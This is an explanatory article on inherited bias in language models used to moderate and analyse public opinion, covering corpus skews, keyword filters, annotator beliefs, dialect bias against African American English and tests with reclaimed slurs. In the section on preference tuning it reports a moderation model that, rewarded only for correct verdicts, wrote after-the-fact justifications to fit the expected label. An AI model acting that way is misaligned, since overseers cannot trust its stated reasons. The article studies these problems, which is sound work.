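# Inherited bias in language models that analyse and moderate public opinion

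## What do language models do with public opinion, and what counts as bias?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then classify, summarise or write text. Platforms, governments and researchers now use large language models (LLMs) to moderate and analyse what the public says. Content moderation means deciding whether a post stays up, comes down, or carries a restriction or label under a platform's rules. Opinion analysis means labelling, counting or summarising the views that people express. In either task, a model's mistakes can affect one group or viewpoint more than another. Such a pattern is inherited bias when it comes from the model's training text, human labels or later tuning.

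LLM moderation has spread quickly. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a primer for the civil-liberties group ECNL, called it largely experimental. A year later, TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) listed LLMs among the tools the company was starting to use. That October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) described Meta and other companies as actively moving to LLMs.

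### One post through a moderation system

Suppose a woman writes a post about a town meeting she attended. She quotes a slur that someone there called her and reports that the council voted to close the clinic.

On a large platform, software examines a post before any person does. TikTok runs automated checks before a post appears. If they find nothing, the post goes up. If they find a possible violation, the system removes the post automatically when it has high confidence, and otherwise sends it to a human moderator. An author whose post is removed can appeal to a human moderator. A published post may also be reviewed later if users report it or it draws many views.

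"High confidence" refers to a numerical score. The system scores the post, usually between 0 and 1, and acts if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. *Toxic Comments*, a documentation page, describes the default settings once used by Coral, comment software for news sites. If a comment scored above 0.8, the software warned its writer and gave them a chance to reword it. If the new version still scored above 0.8, it went into a queue, where a moderator saw the score and made the decision. A newsroom that set the threshold at 0.6 would have held back more comments with the same scoring model.

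Coral's scores came from Perspective API, a free classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and will switch off at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Like other systems of the older kind, Perspective learned from a large number of comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and reproduced their labels on new comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it and describes the limits of its scores. Perspective scored a short text without considering the speaker, the target or the conversation, so it had little basis for distinguishing the woman quoting the slur from the man who shouted it. It scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and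 half not, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.8 did not mean that four in five such comments were toxic.

A classifier like this receives no written rule when it judges a post, so to change the rule, a platform has to collect new labels and train it again. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative that LLMs made possible, in which the operator puts its written policy into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and the model judges the post against it. The operator can then change the rule by editing the text. In 2025, OpenAI released two models built for this (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*). TechInformed reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that large classifiers trained on labels can still do better on some complex risks, and that cost and delay can limit constant use of the new models.

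Researchers at Meta write the procedure down exactly. In Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, the prompt joins an instruction, a policy and the content, and the model returns a probability that the content breaks the policy. The system flags the post if

P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold, which the operator sets by trying values on a separate batch of labelled posts. Their sample prompt also contains the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. That is context Perspective never had. It also means that the verdict can depend on who the author appears to be.

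Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policies of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. Models given Bluesky's short label definitions flagged roughly half as many posts once the researchers added detailed rules. Such sensitivity to instructions is useful when the operator intends the effect, but *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can also alter the verdict on an unchanged post. Palla and colleagues cite evidence that replacing paragraphs with bullet points can be enough.

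### Other things a model may do with the same post

Other systems may also process the woman's post as an opinion about the clinic. A researcher might have a model label its stance, meaning whether it is for, against or neutral towards the closure. Sentiment is a separate label for emotional tone, and it often doesn't match the stance. "Wonderful, they've closed the clinic" sounds cheerful but opposes the closure. The council might use a model to condense several thousand consultation comments into a single page, where her comment is cut to half a sentence or left out. A platform might use a model to explain to her why her post was removed, or to suggest a rewording before she publishes it. Wisniak lists both among the potential uses of LLMs in moderation.

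Researchers also use moderation tools to measure online discourse at scale. Hartmann and colleagues found 50 studies in computational social science that used Perspective this way, often for things it was not built to detect. In one test they cite, on congressional tweets, its agreement with human coders of political incivility never exceeded an F1 score of 0.33, where 1 is perfect, at any threshold tried. Unlike a wrongful removal, which affects one author's post, a bad measurement affects a published finding about a whole population, and nobody receives a notice that they can appeal.

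### How a developer makes such a model

A language model first learns from a training corpus, a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. By the end, before anyone has given it a platform's rules on which posts are allowed, the model associates words and phrases with the contexts in which people tend to use them.

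Annotators, the people who label texts for training or testing, mark posts as harmful or harmless, and the developer trains the moderation model to match their labels. Good labels are scarce. According to Liu and colleagues, policy makers at Meta first label a few hundred examples themselves to set the standard. They say that expert reviewers then need a couple of months of training to follow it, and afterwards produce a few hundred labels a week.

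In preference tuning, the developer adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. Often a second model, the reward model, learns from people's ratings and then stands in for them. A model can learn shortcuts from rewards. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a moderation model only for reaching the right verdict, its written explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly wrote justifications after the fact to fit the expected label. A model's explanation of why a post was removed may therefore not show how it reached that decision.

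### Counting the errors

A moderation system's false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful posts that it doesn't flag.

If a system checks 10,000 harmless posts from each of two groups and flags 200 from the first and 400 from the second, its false positive rates are 2% and 4%. It is right about 97% of the 20,000 posts, but a harmless post from the second group is twice as likely to be flagged, which is called over-flagging. If each group is also the target of 1,000 abusive posts, and the system catches 900 of those aimed at the first group and 700 of those aimed at the second, its miss rates are 10% and 30%. The second group then suffers from under-protection as well. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more of the abuse but also flag more harmless posts, and raising it would do the reverse.

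Harmful posts are rare, and that makes real figures easy to misread. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged only 27 harmful. Bluesky's own moderation system flagged nothing wrongly in that sample but missed 88% of the harmful posts. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.5, missed 33%, and 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Its false positive rate nevertheless works out at only about 1.5%, because harmless posts outnumbered harmful ones by 36 to 1. "It leaves more than 98% of harmless posts alone" and "nearly half its flags are wrong" are both true of the same system. (With 27 harmful posts in the sample, the miss rates are rough.)

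### Four things people mean by bias

One meaning of bias is unequal error rates, as in the example of the two groups. To measure them, a tester needs many posts from each group and an agreed right answer for each post.

A contrast pair requires much less. The tester writes two texts that differ in a single respect, such as the group they name, and checks whether the model's verdict changes. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, harmless sentences like "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. Contrast pairs and group totals can disagree. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out in a group's totals even when the verdict changes within individual pairs. A model that gives both texts in every pair the same verdict may still flag one group more often, because that group writes in a dialect that the pairs didn't test.

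Bias can also mean favouring one side of a dispute. Neither supporters nor opponents of the clinic closure are breaking any rule, but a model might label the opponents' posts as rude more readily, or write a warmer paragraph for the supporters. Measuring this bias requires deciding what counts as neutral, which the two sides may well dispute too.

Omission is harder to spot because there is no wrong verdict to notice. A summary of the clinic consultation could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one objection that only wheelchair users raised. Somebody has to go back to the original comments to find the gap. On a larger scale, a 2025 joint declaration by United Nations and regional free-expression officials, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, warned that AI moderation risks the "erasure of linguistic and cultural diversity".

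### Who decides what is correct?

To calculate any error rate, researchers compare a model's decisions with labels that they assume correctly identify the harmful posts. They call these labels the ground truth, but the labels are usually the judgements of a handful of people.

People disagree in patterned ways about what is offensive. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that participants' toxicity ratings correlated with their own experience of harassment, their membership of a group that harassers often target, and their attitude to filtering online discussion. Even when participants all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. For *Mod-Guide* (2026), Das, Alam and colleagues worked with 22 members of the Hindu and Chakma minorities in Bangladesh to collect 132 examples of speech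 that hurt by dismissing or misrepresenting them, without open hostility. Annotators from the majority could easily overlook such remarks. If they did, a model that copied their labels would miss the remarks too, but would still score well on a test that the same annotators had labelled.

The Bluesky benchmark has a ground truth of this kind. Two of its co-authors labelled each post separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed closely, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they were colleagues on one research team. Perspective's public definition of toxicity required a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of the discussion, but its annotators could apply the label if either condition held. A verdict that looked wrong under the definition might therefore have accurately reproduced the annotators' labels.

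A written policy doesn't settle every case either. When two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Liu and colleagues observe that moderators have no equivalent of the compilers that check programmers' code. A false positive rate of 4% therefore depends on who judged the posts, and readers need to know who those judges were. Contrast pairs avoid part of this difficulty, because one can object to a verdict that changes with the group named without first deciding whether the sentence is acceptable, but someone must still decide that the two texts deserve the same treatment.

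### Inherited bias, bias by design and plain error

Suppose the platform takes the woman's post down. That would be inherited bias if most posts containing that slur in the training data were abusive and the model therefore flags the word even when its target is reporting the abuse. LLMs are known to confuse mentioning a word with using it, although Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* reports that asking the model to reason step by step substantially reduced the resulting false positives.

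Perhaps, instead, the platform's policy bans the word in every context, including quotation, and the model applied that policy. Any resulting unfairness to the people the word targets is bias by design, meaning that it comes from the operator's instructions or settings, whether or not the operator foresaw it. Or perhaps the software cut the post off before the sentence that explained the quotation. That is plain error, as long as it affects everyone's posts equally.

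The remedies differ (retrain the model, rewrite the policy, fix the software), so it matters which explanation is true. One way to find out is to change the instructions given to the same model, then give the same instructions to a different model. The Bluesky study contains a version of each comparison. The drop in flagging when the same models received detailed rules shows that instructions can have a large effect. But training outweighed instructions in Llama Guard, a guard model, meaning one built to judge whether text is harmful. It had an F1 score of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model from which Meta derived it, and giving it the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. These comparisons show what makes a model severe, but not which groups it treats more severely, because neither separates the results by group.

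Outsiders can rarely run such comparisons on a system in commercial use. Researchers spent years documenting how Perspective treated different groups' speech unequally, but Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody could trace the causes, because Jigsaw had not documented who the annotators were or where the comments came from, and had retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes.

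## How does bias get into a model?

A developer gathers a training corpus, filters it, trains a model on what is left, adds human labels, and tunes the model towards preferred answers. Researchers have found skews against particular groups at each of these stages. But a skew in the data doesn't prove that the data caused a model's bias. To show the cause, researchers have to train two models that differ only in the suspected cause and compare them. Few have done this, because training is expensive. Most of the evidence comes from audits of data, or from tests of finished models whose training the researchers could not change.

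### What the web contains

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, which contains 365 million documents from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. They looked up the server locations of 175,000 pages and found just over half in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, India had 34, the Philippines had one, and Pakistan and Nigeria had fewer than one each, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian newspaper can rent a server in Virginia.

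Newer corpora are much larger but still uneven. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses to assign regions to the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, but the method worked for only 26% of them. Among those, the amount of text varied more than a hundredfold between world regions. British English had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa from Malawi had 546. No world region was missing altogether, although an earlier analysis of only a sample of the English text had seemed to show a gap for the whole Caribbean. In about a third of the language and country combinations that the team studied closely, a single website supplied more than half of the documents, so a large number of documents does not always mean a wide range of sources.

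Training data also represents varieties of English unequally. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default? (2026)* traces an advantage for American English from the training data to the text models write. African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety spoken by many Black Americans, is very scarce in training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora with a dialect classifier, which identified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general-purpose corpora as AAE.

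The true share is probably lower. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of AAE in fewer than half of the texts that the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. For about half of the texts in the filtered version of C4 that did have AAE features, the annotators also doubted that the writer was a native speaker. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. This material therefore gives a model few examples of AAE, and some of them are imitations.

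The corpus also shapes what a model associates with a group's name. If pages that mention a group are often about war or crime, the model becomes likely to follow the group's name with words about war or crime. This happens whether the pages attack the group, report on attacks against it or defend it.

Dodge and colleagues looked for this effect in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions, each forcing a choice between two ethnicities. One described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together, then asked which was a bad driver. The model's answers were among the most favourable to Jewish people and among the least favourable to Arab people. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent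 from its Al Jazeera articles.

The corpus and the model lean the same way, as one would expect if the corpus were the cause. But Dodge and colleagues state that they have not shown a causal link. To show one, they would have had to train a second model on text without the gap.

### What developers filter out

Raw web text is full of spam and pornography, so developers filter it before training. C4's developers dropped any page that contained even one word from a blocklist. The list was originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. If the woman from the town meeting had published her account on a website in 2019, the filter could have dropped the whole page because of the slur she quoted.

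Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had skipped this step and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets and census data estimated each document's dialect. Only 31% of the excluded documents fell into groups of mainly sexual pages, while others were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that named a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Among 50 such pages checked by hand, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

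Still, the blocklist explains only part of the shortage, because AAE was already rare before filtering. By Deas and colleagues' count, the blocklist cut AAE's share of the documents by about a third, from 0.11% to 0.07%.

Many developers also use a "quality" filter. They train a classifier to tell trusted text, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that most resemble the trusted text. This favours people who write in the trusted style. *Who's in and who's out? (2024)* cites a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from wealthier, urban and larger schools.

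*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. Subject matter often made more difference than geography. One set of rules, from a model called Gopher, removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from legal sites, but its removal rates for world regions ranged only from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Language detectors treat each page as being in one language, so they can discard English writing from places where people mix English with other languages.

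These problems persist in recent tools. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAE and White-aligned texts from a large recent web collection. Thirteen gave the AAE texts lower scores on average, which makes those texts more likely to be removed.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from a 2024 web snapshot and kept those that at least one filter had flagged. C4's old word list, which accounted for many of the flags, caught 77% of the kept sentences about transgender people, compared with 49% of those about cisgender people. It caught 61% of those about women, compared with 47% of those about men. Because the sample contained only flagged sentences, these figures do not show how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary page about each group. A second list, made up of slurs, caught a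 slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people, because it lacked terms for transgender people.

Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' mistakes, because the researchers picked many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. *What Are They Filtering Out? (2025)* supports the finding on gender, since every word list and harm classifier it covers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

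All of these studies audit data or filters. They show what is left out of training data, but none of them trains a model to test the effect. They also cover only open corpora and published filters, because the makers of many leading commercial models keep their training data secret.

### How an identity word becomes a warning sign

At Jigsaw, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked out why the company's early classifiers scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and then changed the training to check. Their classifier had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. In their test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

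P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

More than half of the comments containing the word were therefore toxic, compared with about one in ten comments overall. This can happen even if the annotators make no mistakes. The classifier was trained on too few harmless comments containing the word to learn that the word itself is not an insult.

The team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to bring the toxic share for each affected word into line with the rest of the data. A control model received 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead. They trained each version ten times, and tested it on made-up sentences that differed only in the identity they named. To measure the unevenness, they added up the gaps between the overall false positive rate, FPR, and the rate for each identity term t:

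Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

The targeted passages reduced this total by 29%, while the random ones left it 5% higher. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The imbalance was therefore a cause of the bias, though much of the unevenness remained after the fix, and the classifier was small and of a type that predates LLMs.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, see the same mechanism in results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. Four systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but were right about only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. They attribute the gap to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but very little friendly use of slurs. This is plausible, but nobody retrained the four systems to test it.

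### What annotators bring to the labels

Labels also reflect the opinions of the people who supply them. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

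By contrast, the same participants rated everyday posts in AAE as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), but no more offensive. Black and White participants did not differ in how offensive they found these posts. A second study imitated an ordinary labelling job, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Its conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, although some of these posts also contained vulgar words. The two studies give strong evidence that annotators' beliefs affect whether they recognise racism, and weaker evidence that beliefs explain why AAE posts are rated more harshly.

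To see whether models pick up these attitudes, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with the annotators' ratings. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. They did not train a separate classifier on each group's labels, which would have tested the cause directly. Labels also depend on how researchers set the task. In an earlier experiment that Sabadin and colleagues summarise, annotators called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the author's likely dialect.

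### What preference tuning corrects, and what it leaves

If the reward model used in preference tuning gives a dialect lower scores, the language model trained with it may learn to avoid that dialect or treat it as a fault. Mire and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in AAE and mainstream American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that these reward models often scored the AAE texts lower and steered conversations towards mainstream English. They were also about 4% less accurate with AAE, meaning that their scores matched people's choice of the better answer less often. The study tested finished reward models, so measuring the effect of the bias on a chatbot would require tuning the same model twice, once with a biased reward model and once with a corrected one.

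The best-known evidence on dialect comes from a 2024 study in *Nature* by Hofmann and colleagues. They adapted a method from research on human prejudice, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The models attributed more negative traits to the AAE writers, matched them with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death.

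When the prompt named Black people openly, the same models gave much more favourable answers. This gap between open and hidden prejudice was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. A likely reason is that raters mark down an insult to Black people but seldom see a pair of answers that differ only because of a user's dialect. Tuning would then correct the open prejudice but not the hidden prejudice. The evidence fits this explanation, but it comes from comparing finished models, which differ in more than their tuning.

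Haq and Saldías found another sign that safety tuning depends on explicit words. They collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models refused more requests when a user said he was Black. When the request was in AAE and did not mention race, the models almost never refused, but their answers were more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion. However, the experiment used only one scripted request for each dialect, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

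### Does partisan text change a model's verdicts?

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues used political text to test more directly whether the corpus matters. They trained existing language models further on news or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right, then used the same labelled examples to teach the resulting models to detect hate speech and misinformation. Since the starting model and the labels were the same, any consistent difference had to come from the added text.

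Overall accuracy changed little, but the models made different mistakes. Models trained on extra left-leaning text were better at recognising hate speech against minorities, such as Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on extra right-leaning text were better at recognising it against White people and men. When detecting misinformation, models tended to be stricter with sources from the opposite political side. A test that measured only overall accuracy would have missed most of these differences.

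The experiment shows that political text in a corpus can change what a moderation model catches. But the models were small by today's standards and the added text was deliberately one-sided, so it remained unclear how much of a current model's leaning comes from its corpus. Ceron and colleagues studied this question in 2025 with OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data. They found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the model's positions on policy issues tended to match the dominant position in the data. This is again a correlation, but it concerns a model's actual corpus rather than one altered for an experiment.

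A finished model's political leaning is hard to trace to its source. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models label news articles as left, centre or right. All four more often placed articles about elections too far to the right than too far to the left, but three of them erred to the left on articles about race. A single inherited ideology would not obviously produce that mixture. A political tilt can also come from outside training, through an operator's instructions, such as those the developer xAI gives its model Grok, or through a persona prompt, which tells a model to judge as a particular kind of person.

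### Why deleting hostile text can backfire

Removing hostile text before training may reduce the prejudice a model learns, but it may also make a moderation model worse at recognising hostility. Longpre and colleagues tested this trade-off in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024) by training otherwise similar models on differently filtered versions of a corpus. Models trained on less toxic text produced less toxic writing, but they were also worse at identifying toxic writing by others. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it means a moderation model misses more abuse.

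Filtering training data by keyword makes the problem worse. It removes pages that use a slur to attack someone, along with pages where the target reports the attack or a historian explains the word. The model then has less chance to learn how the word is used in each setting. Dodge and colleagues point out that the filter also misses hateful writing that contains no listed word. Developers must later teach the model to tell attacks from other uses of the word, with scarce human labels.

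Filters can also make a model worse at handling the language of the people they were meant to protect. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues that showed this effect when developers filtered on words associated with a minority. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that deleting one side's partisan text could similarly weaken a model's ability to recognise abuse of the groups that side writes about most.

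Keeping everything also has drawbacks. C4's blocklist did remove many texts that Deas and colleagues' annotators considered demeaning to AAE speakers. The annotators disagreed so much about which texts were stereotyped, however, that the exact proportions are unreliable. Instead of filtering, Dixon and colleagues kept the abusive comments, so the classifier could still learn from them, and added harmless sentences containing the same identity words.

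## Whose ordinary speech is wrongly flagged as harmful?

A classifier that has learned to associate certain words and grammar with harm will also flag harmless posts that share them, and the burden falls on people who speak that way every day. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, which scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In African American English (AAE), the two sentences mean the same thing, and AAE speakers do not consider the second rude.

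### African American English

To find out where such scores come from, Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled and researchers often used to train hate-speech detectors. They used a dialect classifier to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. The higher this estimate, the more often crowdworkers had marked the tweet "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

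The team then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The other classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets. Lenient errors were more common for White-aligned English. Among tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, the first classifier labelled 7.9% of the White-aligned ones harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE.

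Yet that classifier was more accurate on AAE overall, at 94.3% against 87.5%. The 94.3% and the 46.3% can both be true only if annotators had marked at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, so a classifier that leaned towards "offensive" was usually right by their standard. The smaller collection began with a search for about 1,000 terms from an online hate speech database, and some of those terms are common in casual AAE. The 46.3% therefore describes a small and unusual pool of tweets rather than everyday AAE.

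The researchers ran both classifiers on a more ordinary sample of 56 million tweets, gathered without such a search. AAE tweets were more than twice as likely as White-aligned tweets to be labelled offensive or abusive. Dialect is a rough stand-in for race, so the researchers also used 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely as tweets by White authors to be labelled offensive.

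Sap and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers were reacting to what tweets said or misreading the dialect. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of workers. One set saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and a reminder that dialect can hint at the author's race, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race directly. Workers who saw only the text judged that tweets in African American English could offend somebody 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who were told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race.

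Since the tweets were the same, part of the harshness must have come from how people read them. But the experiment cannot show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. In a later survey, Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs also affect their labels.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem extended beyond one or two datasets. They trained the same simple word-counting classifier on five sets of labelled tweets and tested each version on tweets by people whose vocabulary matched that of mostly Black or mostly White areas. The classifiers had 11 negative labels, including spam, and gave nine of them significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets.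 The widest gap came from one version, which labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of White-aligned ones.

The gap remained even when the annotators had more expertise. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets, and the classifier trained on it still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

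### Might one group simply post more abuse?

These last figures are raw flag rates, meaning the share of all a group's posts that a system flags. They are open to an obvious objection: perhaps one group's posts contain more abuse. A group's flag rate depends on two things, how the system treats its posts and how many of them are harmful:

P(flag) = P(flag | harmless) × P(harmless) + P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful).

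A system could flag 2% of harmless posts and 90% of harmful ones, whoever writes them. If 1% of one group's posts and 5% of another's were harmful, it would flag 2.9% of the first group's posts and 6.4% of the second's. It would flag the second group's posts more than twice as often, even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, because nobody had labelled the tweets in their comparison as abusive or harmless. As a partial check, they compared only tweets containing the same strong word. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which many African Americans use casually and which appeared 15 times as often in the Black-aligned tweets. The gaps mostly shrank, and some reversed. The classifier trained on the largest dataset flagged practically every tweet containing the word as hateful or abusive, whichever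 group it came from.

A word that triggers a flag almost automatically will penalise whoever uses it most, but this one explains little of the gap between the two groups. That classifier flagged about 29% of Black-aligned tweets as hateful or abusive and 14% of White-aligned ones. Differences in how often people used this word and a common sexist insult, which the researchers also checked, can explain only about 3 percentage points of that 15-point gap. The rest could come from other strong words, innocent features of African American English or real abuse. Davidson and colleagues suspect that innocent features play a part, but they did not examine which ones the classifiers had picked up.

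Error rates on harmless posts answer the objection better, because a group's false positive rate doesn't rise just because it posts more abuse. The gap between 46.3% and 9.0% is close to this kind of evidence, though the tweets "not marked offensive" could include a few marked as hate speech. A weakness is its reliance on the crowdworkers' labels. When they wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet offensive, it dropped out of the harmless pool and a classifier that repeated their mistake was scored as correct, which hides over-flagging. Labelling an abusive tweet as harmless would instead exaggerate over-flagging.

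Results from contrast pairs don't depend on how much abuse each group posts, because the tester chooses both texts. No fact about Black Twitter users' behaviour could justify a score of 95% for one way of saying "I saw him yesterday" and 6% for another. But a pair can't show how many real posts a system gets wrong, so contrast pairs are most convincing when combined with evidence from real posts. The two kinds of evidence agree for AAE and the classifiers of that period.

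### Drag queens and reclaimed slurs

Many LGBTQ people trade friendly insults, a practice linguists call mock impoliteness, which helps them cope with hostility from outside. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts scored higher than those of white nationalists.

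The comparison needs some care. Perspective was built to detect rudeness, so it may wrongly give a low score to a white nationalist who calls for expelling a minority in polite sentences. An account's score, like any raw rate, also doesn't separate wrongly flagged tweets from correctly flagged ones, and some of the drag queens' tweets may really have been abusive. The researchers' reading of the tweets is stronger evidence. They found conventionally offensive words that carried a different meaning among LGBTQ speakers.

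In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested reclaimed slurs more directly. They interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at 16 charities and campaign groups, then wrote 3,728 short test cases covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless speech. For every case the team kept, at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label.

One contrast pair from the set consists of an attack, "You are just a n***** to me", and an expression of affection between friends, "I really do love my n*****s, man." The second also uses the "-a" spelling of the word. A detector that accounts for the word's purpose should flag only the first.

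The four systems tested were two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, an older language model, which the researchers had trained on different sets of labelled tweets. They were right about only 18% to 40% of the 81 reclaimed slurs. These errors look worse when compared with the results for hateful slurs.

| System | Hateful uses of slurs flagged | Reclaimed slurs flagged | Denunciations that quote hate flagged |
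|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first dataset | 60.4% | 60.5% | 73.4% |
| BERT, second dataset | 41.0% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% | 84.4% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% | 20.2% |

None of the systems flagged hateful slurs more often than reclaimed ones, though a useful detector would do so by a wide margin. Small differences between the columns mean little, because the two groups of cases may contain different mixes of slurs. SiftNinja missed 91% of all the hateful cases in HateCheck but flagged four in five reclaimed slurs.

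Accuracy also varied greatly between words, which the averages do not show. One BERT version correctly passed 17 of the 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, while the other three systems got all 19 wrong. On 32 cases with two forms of an anti-gay slur, the best system got two right. Röttger and colleagues wrote the tests by hand, with only a few cases per word, so the results do not give an error rate for real posts. They also counted any Perspective score above 0.5 as a flag, so a newsroom using Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would have held back fewer comments.

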